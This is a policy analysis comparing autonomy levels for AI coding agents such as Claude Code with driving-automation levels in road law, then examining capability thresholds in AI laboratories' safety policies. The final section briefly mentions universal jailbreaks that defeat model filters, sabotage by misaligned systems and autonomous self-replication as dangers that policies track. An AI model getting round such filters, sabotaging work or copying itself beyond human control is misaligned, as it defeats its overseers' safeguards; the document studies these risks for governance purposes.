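Public documents and source code don't show which settings people choose, but Anthropic examined this in a study of how customers use its agents. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Among users with at least 750 sessions, the share was above 40 per cent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy Anthropic*. The same product therefore tends to operate at a higher level of autonomy as its user gains experience, even if the maker changes nothing.

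Trust may not explain the whole increase. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's account, notes that Claude Code required approval of each action by default, and some users may have taken time to set it up as they preferred. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have kept supervising the agent by intervening occasionally instead of approving actions in advance.

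A regulator who graded Claude Code by its typical use would miss the sessions in which it works alone for longest. A turn is the period in which the agent works before handing back to the user, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, as jc-aiwiki reports. The growth was smooth across new model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them.

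A product's maker can also change the level for most users at once. In August 2026, Claude Code stopped asking users to approve each action in new sessions on several Anthropic plans, unless the customer had set a different default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a separate program checks each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, so the level can change in the middle of a session.

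This arrangement is hard to place on a scale of user roles. The user does less, which suggests a higher level, but software still checks each action beforehand. A statute that required "approval" would have to specify whether software can give it. Requiring a person to approve actions might achieve little, since users had been approving 97 per cent of the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the requests switched off.

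### Grading capability and permission separately

Grading capability (C1 to C5) and permission (A1 to A5) separately, as Zheng and colleagues do at ExxonMobil, is one way to handle changeable settings.

| Grade | Capability: what the system is able to do | Permission: what the company lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Carry out a single task at a person's request |
| 2 | Help people make decisions | Recommend, while people take every action |
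| 3 | Complete a defined task with tools | Act under supervision |
| 4 | Plan and complete work towards a goal | Act within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Run an entire operation | Decide alone within policies set in advance |

Reviewers grade capability first, and a C4 system can receive at most A4. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to decide whether the risk at that permission level is acceptable, and choose a lower level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

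One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. A supervising agent divides the work among four specialised agents. Each of the four is only C3, but the reviewers graded the whole system C4 because together the agents can find a gap, diagnose its cause and start a repair in pursuit of one goal.

ExxonMobil nevertheless runs the system at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves important actions. One reason is that a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data that depends on the gaps being filled correctly. Another is that supervision is practical, because people can check the results against the original data and reverse a repair. Zheng and colleagues also warn of silent errors, which weaken the second reason because people can't reverse an error they haven't noticed.

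The company could equally have chosen A2, with the system recommending repairs and people carrying them out. The permission grade is therefore the company's decision, and an inspector only has to check whether the system stays within it.

The line between A3 and A4 still needs a more precise definition. At A3, an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some means of limiting the damage. A company could argue that almost any unsupervised agent meets the last condition. The grades also come from employees of the company that uses the systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether different reviewers would assign the same grades.

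### Autonomy as one input among several

The TrustX classification by Liu and colleagues gives autonomy a smaller role. Autonomy is one of the twelve dimensions that determine an agent's risk tier, and the assessor also selects a separate autonomy level from 1 to 5. Level 5 automatically puts an agent in the top tier. Levels 3 and 4 matter only in borderline cases between the low and medium tiers.

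The assigned tiers often do not follow the order of autonomy. In a set of worked examples, a decision-support system at Level 1 or 2 is in the top tier because it handles regulated data, while an agent that makes purchases and payments at Level 3 is in the middle tier. This is reasonable if the concern is risk, because a leak of medical records does harm whether or not a person approved each step. A law based on autonomy level alone would rank the two systems in the opposite order.

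More inputs also give raters more to disagree about. Under the TrustX rubric, an agent scores 3 for authority to act if it can execute transactions, and 1 if it can only read or advise. Liu and colleagues describe their payment agent as executing purchases on its own, yet score it 1. A rater who followed the wording would give it 3, and that change alone would put the agent in the top tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective and that results may differ between users.

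Such differences matter more because a single 3 decides the tier. Suppose an agent deserves no 3s, but a rater wrongly gives one 5 per cent of the time on each dimension. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false 3 across twelve dimensions is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The rule works well for catching dangerous agents, but a regulator that adopted it would need an easy way to correct mistakes.

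### Grading a configuration

Defenders of levels can reply that these exercises should have graded particular configurations, which can have a single level even if the product as a whole may not. Driving levels are already assigned to individual features, and autonomy certificates would apply to specific configurations in the same way. On this view, a company would register "Claude Code with approval required for every command", and the level would stay fixed as long as the settings did.

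This is a good answer to the problem of ranges, but it makes the inspector's job much larger. Suppose an agent offers three models, four approval settings and ten tools that customers can switch on or off. It has 3 × 4 × 2¹⁰, or 12,288, possible configurations. Nobody could test them all, and an update to one of the models would affect a third of them.

An inspector could instead grade a product by its limits, meaning the highest level a user can reach without help from the maker or an administrator. A customer who wanted a lower grade would have to lock the settings, because a default determines only how a session starts. Anthropic lets administrators set a default for their whole organisation and turn auto mode off entirely, but only turning it off removes an option from users.

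The inspector would then need records showing that the lock had held, including records of settings changes and human approvals. These may be hard to obtain. Only ten of the 30 agents in the Index provide detailed traces of their actions, and for many business products Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. With a product like Breeze, the platform doesn't control how customers deploy the agents they build, and the customers can't examine the underlying model. To verify such an agent's level, an inspector would need access to both companies.

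## How road law has used the driving levels

Road law has the longest record of what happens when legal duties depend on a level. Most of these duties begin at Level 3, where the system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Level 2, a person still has to watch the road. Carmakers have had years to learn what separates the two levels and which one suits them.

### Duties that begin at Level 3

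In California, a company needs a permit for a Level 3 car but not for a Level 2 car. Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one with technology that meets SAE International's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* forbids anyone to operate a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as the law and the department's rules permit.

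California's permit rules, which don't apply to a product that stays at Level 2, became more demanding in April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase takes 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case and report its mileage, system failures and hard braking, and the DMV can limit its fleet's size, area and speed.

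The federal government has no permit system, but it requires companies to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first ordered these reports in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers crashes in which the vehicle's driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before impact. It treats Level 2 differently from Levels 3 to 5, which it groups together as automated driving systems.

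| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | No report | Monthly report |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less only | No report | Monthly report if the car crashed alone or struck something |

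The 2025 amendment made the line between Levels 2 and 3 more important. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that companies previously had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a duty that now applies only at Level 3 and above. Companies that fail to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA also tied its definitions to the April 2021 edition of J3016, so SAE International's September 2026 edition doesn't change the federal definitions.

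United Nations Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that let the driver look away, and a separate regulation, Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers driver assistance that the driver has to supervise. When Hua and colleagues reviewed the rules in August 2025, UN negotiators were also drafting a broader regulation for Level 3 and above. The draft would require a safety case, a company-wide safety management system, and reports once the cars are in use.

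Germany's Road Traffic Act describes automation in words instead of SAE level numbers. A driver who has turned away from traffic while using a "highly or fully automated" function must take over when the car signals them to or when it is obvious that the function can no longer handle the situation. A 2021 amendment added a separate category for vehicles that need no driver and operate in approved areas under technical supervision.

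China has its own national standard with six levels, numbered 0 to 5, that closely resemble SAE International's. The authorities approve Level 3 models case by case. In December 2025 they approved the first two, from Changan and Arcfox, for use on particular roads at up to 50 and 80 kilometres per hour respectively. Volkswagen has received a permit to test Level 3 in the city of Hefei and hopes to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

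All these rules, whether or not they use the level numbers, separate cars that a person must watch from cars that nobody needs to watch. So the distinction probably reflects a real legal need and would exist without J3016.

### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets its own test for self-driving, without mentioning SAE levels. A car satisfies the test if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so "safely and legally". A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Classification under J3016 also depends on the maker's intention, but the British test requires actual ability as well, which the government must judge before it authorises the car.

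The Act grew out of a joint report that the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission published in January 2022. The Commissions regarded the SAE levels as a useful vocabulary for engineers, but one that was not designed to have legal consequences. They wanted a regulator to set a single threshold at which responsibility would change.

The Commissions also relied on research showing that people are bad at watching a machine passively. They concluded that a driver who is allowed to look away should have to respond only to a clear alert, and that a car is not self-driving if its safety depends on that person noticing anything else. SAE International expects the user of a Level 3 car to react to some obvious faults without an alert, so a car could meet the Level 3 definition and still fail the British test.

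Once the government authorises a car, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". That person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is engaged, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the car drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well the test works.

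The British approach doesn't completely remove the incentive to stay below the threshold. A company that never applies for authorisation can sell its product as driver assistance and leave the driver responsible. The Act partly deals with this by making it an offence to market such a product in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself.

### Who answers for the driving

The best argument for the line between Level 2 and Level 3 is that it settles who is driving, and therefore who is responsible. A court dealing with a speeding car needs to know who was driving, and it can't work that out from the quality of the software. Under a rule based on roles, the driver is the person at Level 2 and the engaged system at Level 3.

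California now applies this reasoning to traffic offences. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice to its manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). In Germany, a car with an automated function must record when control passes between driver and system, so a court can check which was driving at a given moment.

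The division between driver and system is less clear during a handover. Suppose a Level 3 car asks its driver to take over and hits a lorry eight seconds later, before the driver has responded. The system was still driving, but the driver may have had a duty to act. In Germany, drivers may look away from the road at Level 3 but not at Level 2, while the burden of proof shifts only at Level 4.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, would remove this uncertainty by making the system fully responsible whenever a Level 3 feature is engaged. In an essay on the same site as his *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he argues that if anyone ever blames the driver for a crash while the feature is engaged, it wasn't really Level 3.

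Under Koopman's reading, manufacturers would also have a stronger reason to call a feature Level 2 and leave the blame with the driver. He calls the result a "moral crumple zone", a design in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure, much as a car's front end absorbs the impact of a crash.

### Tesla's letters to the DMV

In October 2020 Tesla released a feature called Autosteer on City Streets, which it also called Full Self-Driving, to a small group of employees and customers. According to a letter from NHTSA (2021) to Tesla, the feature drives to a destination the driver chooses, and Tesla says it responds to stop signs and traffic lights and turns at junctions. The feature's level mattered to the California DMV because a Level 3 feature would have needed a permit.

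Tesla told the DMV that the feature was Level 2. In November 2020 it wrote that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and several other hazards, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The following month Eric Williams, Tesla's associate general counsel, wrote to Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch. Williams did not expect changes that would "shift the responsibility for the entire [dynamic driving task] to the system", according to the text published by The Deep Dive, so the final release would still be Level 2.

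Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told the public that the package would lead to a Level 5 system by the end of the year. Electrek noted that the letter seemed to contradict this. In its reply, the DMV recorded that the feature was then Level 2 and that Tesla would seek a permit before putting anything at Level 3 or above on public roads.

A car can count as automated even with an attentive driver present. J3016 keeps a Level 4 design at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. Similarly, under the 2024 text of California DMV's *California Code of Regulations*, a car can be in autonomous mode "with or without a natural person actively supervising". NHTSA later adopted a similar rule for crash reports, under which a prototype counts as an automated driving system if its developer intends the mature version to be one.

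The feature's level therefore depended on what Tesla intended City Streets to become. A finished driver-assistance feature would be Level 2, but if City Streets was an early version of a robotaxi, Tesla's customers were testing a Level 4 system without a permit. Williams stated the company's intention, and the DMV had no test it could use to dispute his answer.

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless-car developer Avride after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA treated the software as an automated driving system despite the monitors. A Tesla customer supervising City Streets had much the same job as those monitors, but the law treated that customer as the driver of a Level 2 car.

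Tesla had a reasonable defence of the Level 2 label. Software that misses emergency vehicles needs constant supervision, and a Level 3 label would have suggested to customers that they could look away. The defence is weaker because the label used to inform drivers also determined whether Tesla needed a permit, and therefore what powers the regulator had.

### Koopman's loophole and two remedies

Koopman (2021), in *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers*, accused the industry of gaming regulation by promoting J3016 as a basis for safety rules, despite that document's own disclaimer. He said the industry also used what he called the "Level 2 loophole" to put test platforms on public roads without oversight.

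His remedy was to separate ordinary production features, such as advanced cruise control, from vehicles that are really tests of automation. Conventional regulation would cover the production features, while the tests would have to follow another SAE document, J3018, which gives guidance on testing automated prototypes on public roads, including how to train and use safety drivers. This would let a regulator supervise the test without suggesting that the person at the wheel could stop paying attention. But the regulator would still have to decide which products were tests, and a company could describe its software as finished.

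In 2024 Koopman proposed a dividing line that is easier to see. A feature would count as "Level 2+" if it met the definition of Level 2 and could also turn at a junction or take a slip road. A feature that could only change lanes on the same road would stay at Level 2. Legislatures would regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3, because both depend on a driver who is likely to have stopped paying close attention.

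An inspector could apply this rule by test-driving the car, without asking what the maker intends, which is a large advantage over J3016. The rule would also have covered City Streets from its first day, regardless of what Tesla's lawyers wrote.

The proposal's weakness is that a car's ability to turn at junctions by itself is only a rough sign that its driver will be inattentive. A car with an excellent system for monitoring the driver's eyes would be subject to the same duties as one without any, and a lane-keeping feature that never leaves the motorway would avoid them even if its users routinely fell asleep. A company could also make the driver tap a button before each turn and argue that the car wasn't choosing its own path. Koopman presents the proposal as the most practical way to change the bills then before legislatures. He had earlier advised governments not to write the SAE levels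 into their safety rules at all.

### A case about advertising

The DMV did eventually act against Tesla, but over its advertising. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) traces the case to marketing that began in May 2021. Tesla had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said its system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences in November 2023.

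An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and concluded in November that the names were misleading. The judge proposed 30-day suspensions of Tesla's state licences to manufacture and sell cars. On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

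Tesla replied on social media that the order was about consumer protection, that no customer had come forward to complain, and that its sales in California would continue. It had argued earlier in the case that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. Tesla nevertheless stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The DMV then closed the matter without suspending either licence, as it announced on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

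The DMV's case against Tesla's advertising depended on the cars being below Level 3, because the ads were misleading only if the cars could not drive themselves. The DMV stated that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla published the ads and still could not in December 2025. It never ruled that Tesla had given its software the wrong level.

The case also showed that a company can give conflicting accounts of its design intent, on which the levels are based. Tesla's advertised claim about trips that require no action described, on its face, a Level 4 or Level 5 design, while Williams's letters described a Level 2 design. A regulator using the company's intent to determine the level would have had to choose between the advertisements and the letters. The DMV treated the advertisements as false, so the Level 2 classification did not change.

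Advertising law was probably the easier route. A court can judge what an ordinary buyer would take a product name to mean, but it can't easily find out what a company intends its software to become. Because the case was about advertising, Tesla only had to change what it called the software, not how the software drove or who supervised it.

### Tesla's unsupervised service

Tesla now runs some cars without anyone supervising from inside. In August 2026, its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, appeared to be operating fully autonomously (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). The fleet's total unsupervised distance rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by early September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

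*Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that by October the total was nearly two million and the Robotaxi service covered parts of six US metropolitan areas. Most of the zones are small, and the cars keep largely to slower roads. Tesla expects unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027. At first, owners could add their cars to the company's managed fleet, so their cars would drive themselves only where the robotaxis already operate.

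In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's cars still carry safety drivers. Lambert attributes this to the company's reluctance to give the DMV the data that California requires above Level 2. If that is right, Tesla is choosing its level partly based on the reporting requirements. A company can run similar cars under the same brand as automated vehicles in Texas and as driver assistance in California, so a count of "Level 4 cars" would partly reflect differences in state law.

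### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Carmakers and reviewers, meanwhile, use labels for systems below Level 3 that J3016 forbids. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes MB.Drive Assist Pro as impressive for a "Level 2++" system. The system assists the driver for a whole journey, on city streets and motorways. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

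The labels exist because Level 2 now covers very different products, from a car that keeps to its lane at a steady speed to one that can cross a city. Buyers want to know which kind they are getting, and they can't tell from the official number because it describes the driver's duty. The plus sign adds information about the car's abilities.

Buyers may read "2++" as nearly Level 3 and conclude that they hardly need to watch the road. Koopman argues that the problem gets worse as the software improves, because a driver who has gone thousands of miles without a fault has little reason to expect one. His proposal to define Level 2+ in law would at least give the label a fixed meaning and attach duties to it.

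### The retreat from Level 3

The market has not developed in order from Level 2 to Level 3 to Level 4. Level 4 taxis reached paying customers at about the same time as Level 3 cars. Honda sold the first Level 3 system in Japan in 2021, followed by Mercedes-Benz in Germany in 2022 and BMW in 2024, according to Hua and colleagues. In 2022, Baidu's Apollo Go was already allowed to offer paid, fully driverless rides in two Chinese cities.

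Several European companies have since turned away from Level 3.

| Company | Level 3 product | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot | Absent from the new S-Class and EQS, with plans to go straight to Level 4 |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3 | Absent from the facelifted 7 Series, with development continuing |
| Stellantis | STLA AutoDrive | On the shelf after the company declared it ready in February 2025 |
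| Volkswagen in China | System under test in Hefei | Deliveries planned for 2027 |

Drive Pilot worked only in heavy motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with detailed maps, and at up to 64 kilometres per hour, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Buyers in Germany paid between 5,000 and 9,000 euros for it, and Americans paid $2,500 a year. An American commuter who used it for 20 minutes on each of 240 working days a year would have paid about $31 per hour of use.

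Jörg Burzer, the chief technology officer of Mercedes-Benz, conceded that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. The company is testing Level 4 taxis in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese software firm Momenta, and Burzer expects Level 4 cars to enter production only after 2030. BMW also cites weak demand, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year* (Chilton, 2026) reports that BMW is extending its Level 2 system to city and country roads in Germany from 2027. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for now while robotaxis advance.

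The law may partly explain why carmakers have retreated from Level 3. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) explains that a maker that takes over responsibility for the driving has to pay for more testing, backup systems and legal risk. A Level 2 system can do more, in more places, while the driver carries the risk. The article also cites high costs, technical difficulties and infrequent use, and the market record doesn't separate their effects from that of liability. Level 3 products this slow and restricted might have failed under any law.

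Some retreat from Level 3 is a sign that the line is working as intended, because a company that isn't confident enough to answer for its system's driving should probably not tell customers to look away. The worry is that the company will sell a Level 2 system instead. Experiments have found that drivers using Level 2 look away from the road more often, and the new Level 2 systems bring that problem from motorways into cities, where there are pedestrians and cyclists. A strict duty at Level 3 combined with a light one at Level 2 may push companies towards the kind of system that relies most on the driver's attention.

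The market record is therefore good evidence against treating the levels as stages of development, though it doesn't undermine them as a description of how driving is divided between the person and the car. A law that relies on Level 3 as an early warning of Level 4 could miss a company that goes directly from supervised cars to driverless taxis, as Tesla is trying to do.

### What crash reports can show

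NHTSA's crash reports can't show on their own whether a higher level is more dangerous. The agency publishes them separately for Level 2 and for automated driving systems, and in 2026 its files covered the period from 16 June 2025 to 15 May 2026. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the NHTSA web page that accompanies the files, warns against several natural comparisons. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the files alone.

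The unequal reporting duties also distort the totals. Suppose a Level 2 system and a Level 4 system each have 100 crashes over the same distance on the same roads, with identical results, but the Level 2 maker learns about only six of its ten most serious crashes.

| Result | Crashes for each system | Level 2 reports | Level 4 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment or vulnerable road user struck | 10 | 6 | 10 |
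| Towing needed, with none of the above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Damage above $1,000 only | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Smaller damage only | 25 | 0 | Some |
| Total | 100 | 6 | At least 75 |

The Level 4 system would appear at least twelve times as dangerous, although the two are equally safe. The numbers are invented, but the missing Level 2 reports are a real problem. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, and many can't send crash data to the maker, which may hear of a crash only from the owner. A maker whose cars do send this data will report more crashes than a rival whose cars don't, so comparisons within Level 2 can also make the maker with better data look less safe.

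NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes misclassify their crashes, reporting a Level 2 system as an automated driving system or the reverse. It is working with them to correct the files. These errors are a problem for any rule that relies on the manufacturer to state the level, because some manufacturers have trouble doing so even on a form that explicitly requires it.

Mileage figures would help compare the levels, but they wouldn't be enough. Robotaxis drive mainly in cities, while Level 2 cars cover many miles on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile and often more severe. California's new rules require companies with permits to report mileage, so the state will be able to calculate crash rates for their vehicles. The rules don't cover Level 2 systems, which fall just below the threshold, so the state will still have no matching rate for them.

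A Level 2 crash rate also measures the driver and the software together. If supervised software makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 99 of every 100, one error gets through every 100,000 miles. A driverless car that makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles has far better software, but twice as many errors get through per mile because nobody is there to catch them. If the company removed the driver from the first car because of its good crash record, uncaught errors would become 100 times as frequent.

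Deaths are too rare to show whether a small fleet is safer than human drivers. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would have an expected 0.024 deaths or so in Tesla's two million unsupervised miles. A record without deaths over that distance would be likely whether the cars were twice as safe as human drivers or ten times as dangerous. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was below the average.

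The reports are much more useful for finding particular defects, which is why NHTSA collects them. In the Avride case, NHTSA identified cars that changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones, and Avride later recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA also investigates driver-assistance software, and in September 2026 it opened an investigation into comma.ai's openpilot, which owners install in their own cars. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles and that 11 other people were injured. Neither investigation required NHTSA to show that one level is more dangerous than another.

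The US government is now considering rules about how automated vehicles behave, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify the abilities an automated driving system needs and assess them with objective, repeatable tests. These tests would provide evidence of safety, which a level can't provide. The planned tests would apply only to automated driving systems, though, so a maker could still avoid them by classifying its software as Level 2.

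## Capability tiers in AI laboratories' safety policies

Tesla's description of what it intended to build influenced which side of California's threshold its software fell on. AI laboratories have even more control, because they write the tiers, test their own models and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Their safety policies began as voluntary promises, but some laws now require large developers to have one.

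### How an if-then policy works

A laboratory first names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. It then tests new models for that ability and, if a model has it, applies safeguards chosen in advance. If the safeguards aren't ready, the laboratory is supposed to hold the model back. Choosing early means the laboratory makes the hard decision before it has a finished product and a launch date.

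Deployment safeguards limit what users can do with a model. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, a model needed full testing if it showed at least a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power, or if six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the smaller improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. In the full tests, the company had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold and apply the stricter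 safeguards.

### A separate ladder for each danger

Anthropic's first policy applied its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to both whole models and safeguards. In October 2024 the company redefined the levels as sets of safeguards only, so that one dangerous ability could trigger stronger safeguards regardless of the model's other abilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, which it applies separately to each danger it tracks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to the company's policy page.

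| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, lower line | Significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use potentially catastrophic weapons | High: giving novices meaningful help to create known threats | Helping actors with low or medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Chemical and biological weapons, upper line | Replacing scarce experts in making new weapons | Critical: helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without people | None |
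| Cyberattacks, lower line | None | High: removing the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Cyberattacks, upper line | None | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance | None |
| Examples of other dangers | Sabotage by misaligned systems | AI self-improvement | Harmful manipulation |

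The policies rate a model separately for each type of risk and give it no overall level. A model can be Critical for cyberattacks but not for biology. Policies also differ in the risks they set thresholds for. Anthropic has no cyberattack threshold, so a model that OpenAI would rate Critical for cyberattacks would not cross one at Anthropic. Rating each risk separately avoids the problem of Systems A and B, where the choice of weights decided which system the law covered.

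Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomy alone a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level it first considered, didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked "model autonomy" as a separate danger. In April 2025 OpenAI instead listed long-range autonomy among topics for further research.

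Autonomy still matters when it accompanies a particular harmful skill. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks only if it can work without a person guiding each step.

Anthropic has also given up on a single order of levels. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but it dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining in its change log that thresholds ["do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels"]. By Anthropic's own account, its levels failed the order test as a ranking of whole models. An order within one ladder is more plausible, since a model that can replace a leading weapons scientist can probably help a student too. Even that isn't certain, because a model might be very useful to experts but bad at teaching novices practical laboratory skills.

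### How Anthropic moved its lines

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In March 2025 Anthropic added CBRN-4, for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It expected this threshold to require a new set of safeguards, ASL-4, and planned to publish the details later.

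Anthropic made the change to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3. This was useful, but the company had not defined the safeguards that the new threshold would require. The same revision also dropped its promise about the next level's tests, which removed a deadline that would have made it prepare.

A smaller revision took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards. Under the revision, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger at this tier came from many people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's filters on almost any topic, more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. The argument is reasonable, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic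 adjusted the standard to the danger or to what it could achieve by the launch.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy changed what a threshold commits the company to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the second column unilaterally.

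Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk.

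This reasoning is coherent, but it makes a threshold much harder for outsiders to use. Even if they knew exactly what a model could do, they would also need to know what competing models could do, and what Anthropic believed about them, to work out whether the company had to wait.

The rewrite also no longer lists the controls that each future level would need, a practice Anthropic had found "overly rigid". A developer should now make a strong argument that the risk is low, which is close to making a safety case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, asks for firmer promises. Anthropic wrote that it would invest in further protection "if required", and Mowshowitz wants it to specify when it would be required and what the company would do.

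### A narrower line for new weapons

The 2026 policy drops radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds and divides the rest into non-novel weapons, which people have made before, and novel ones. In the February version, the upper threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, make weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

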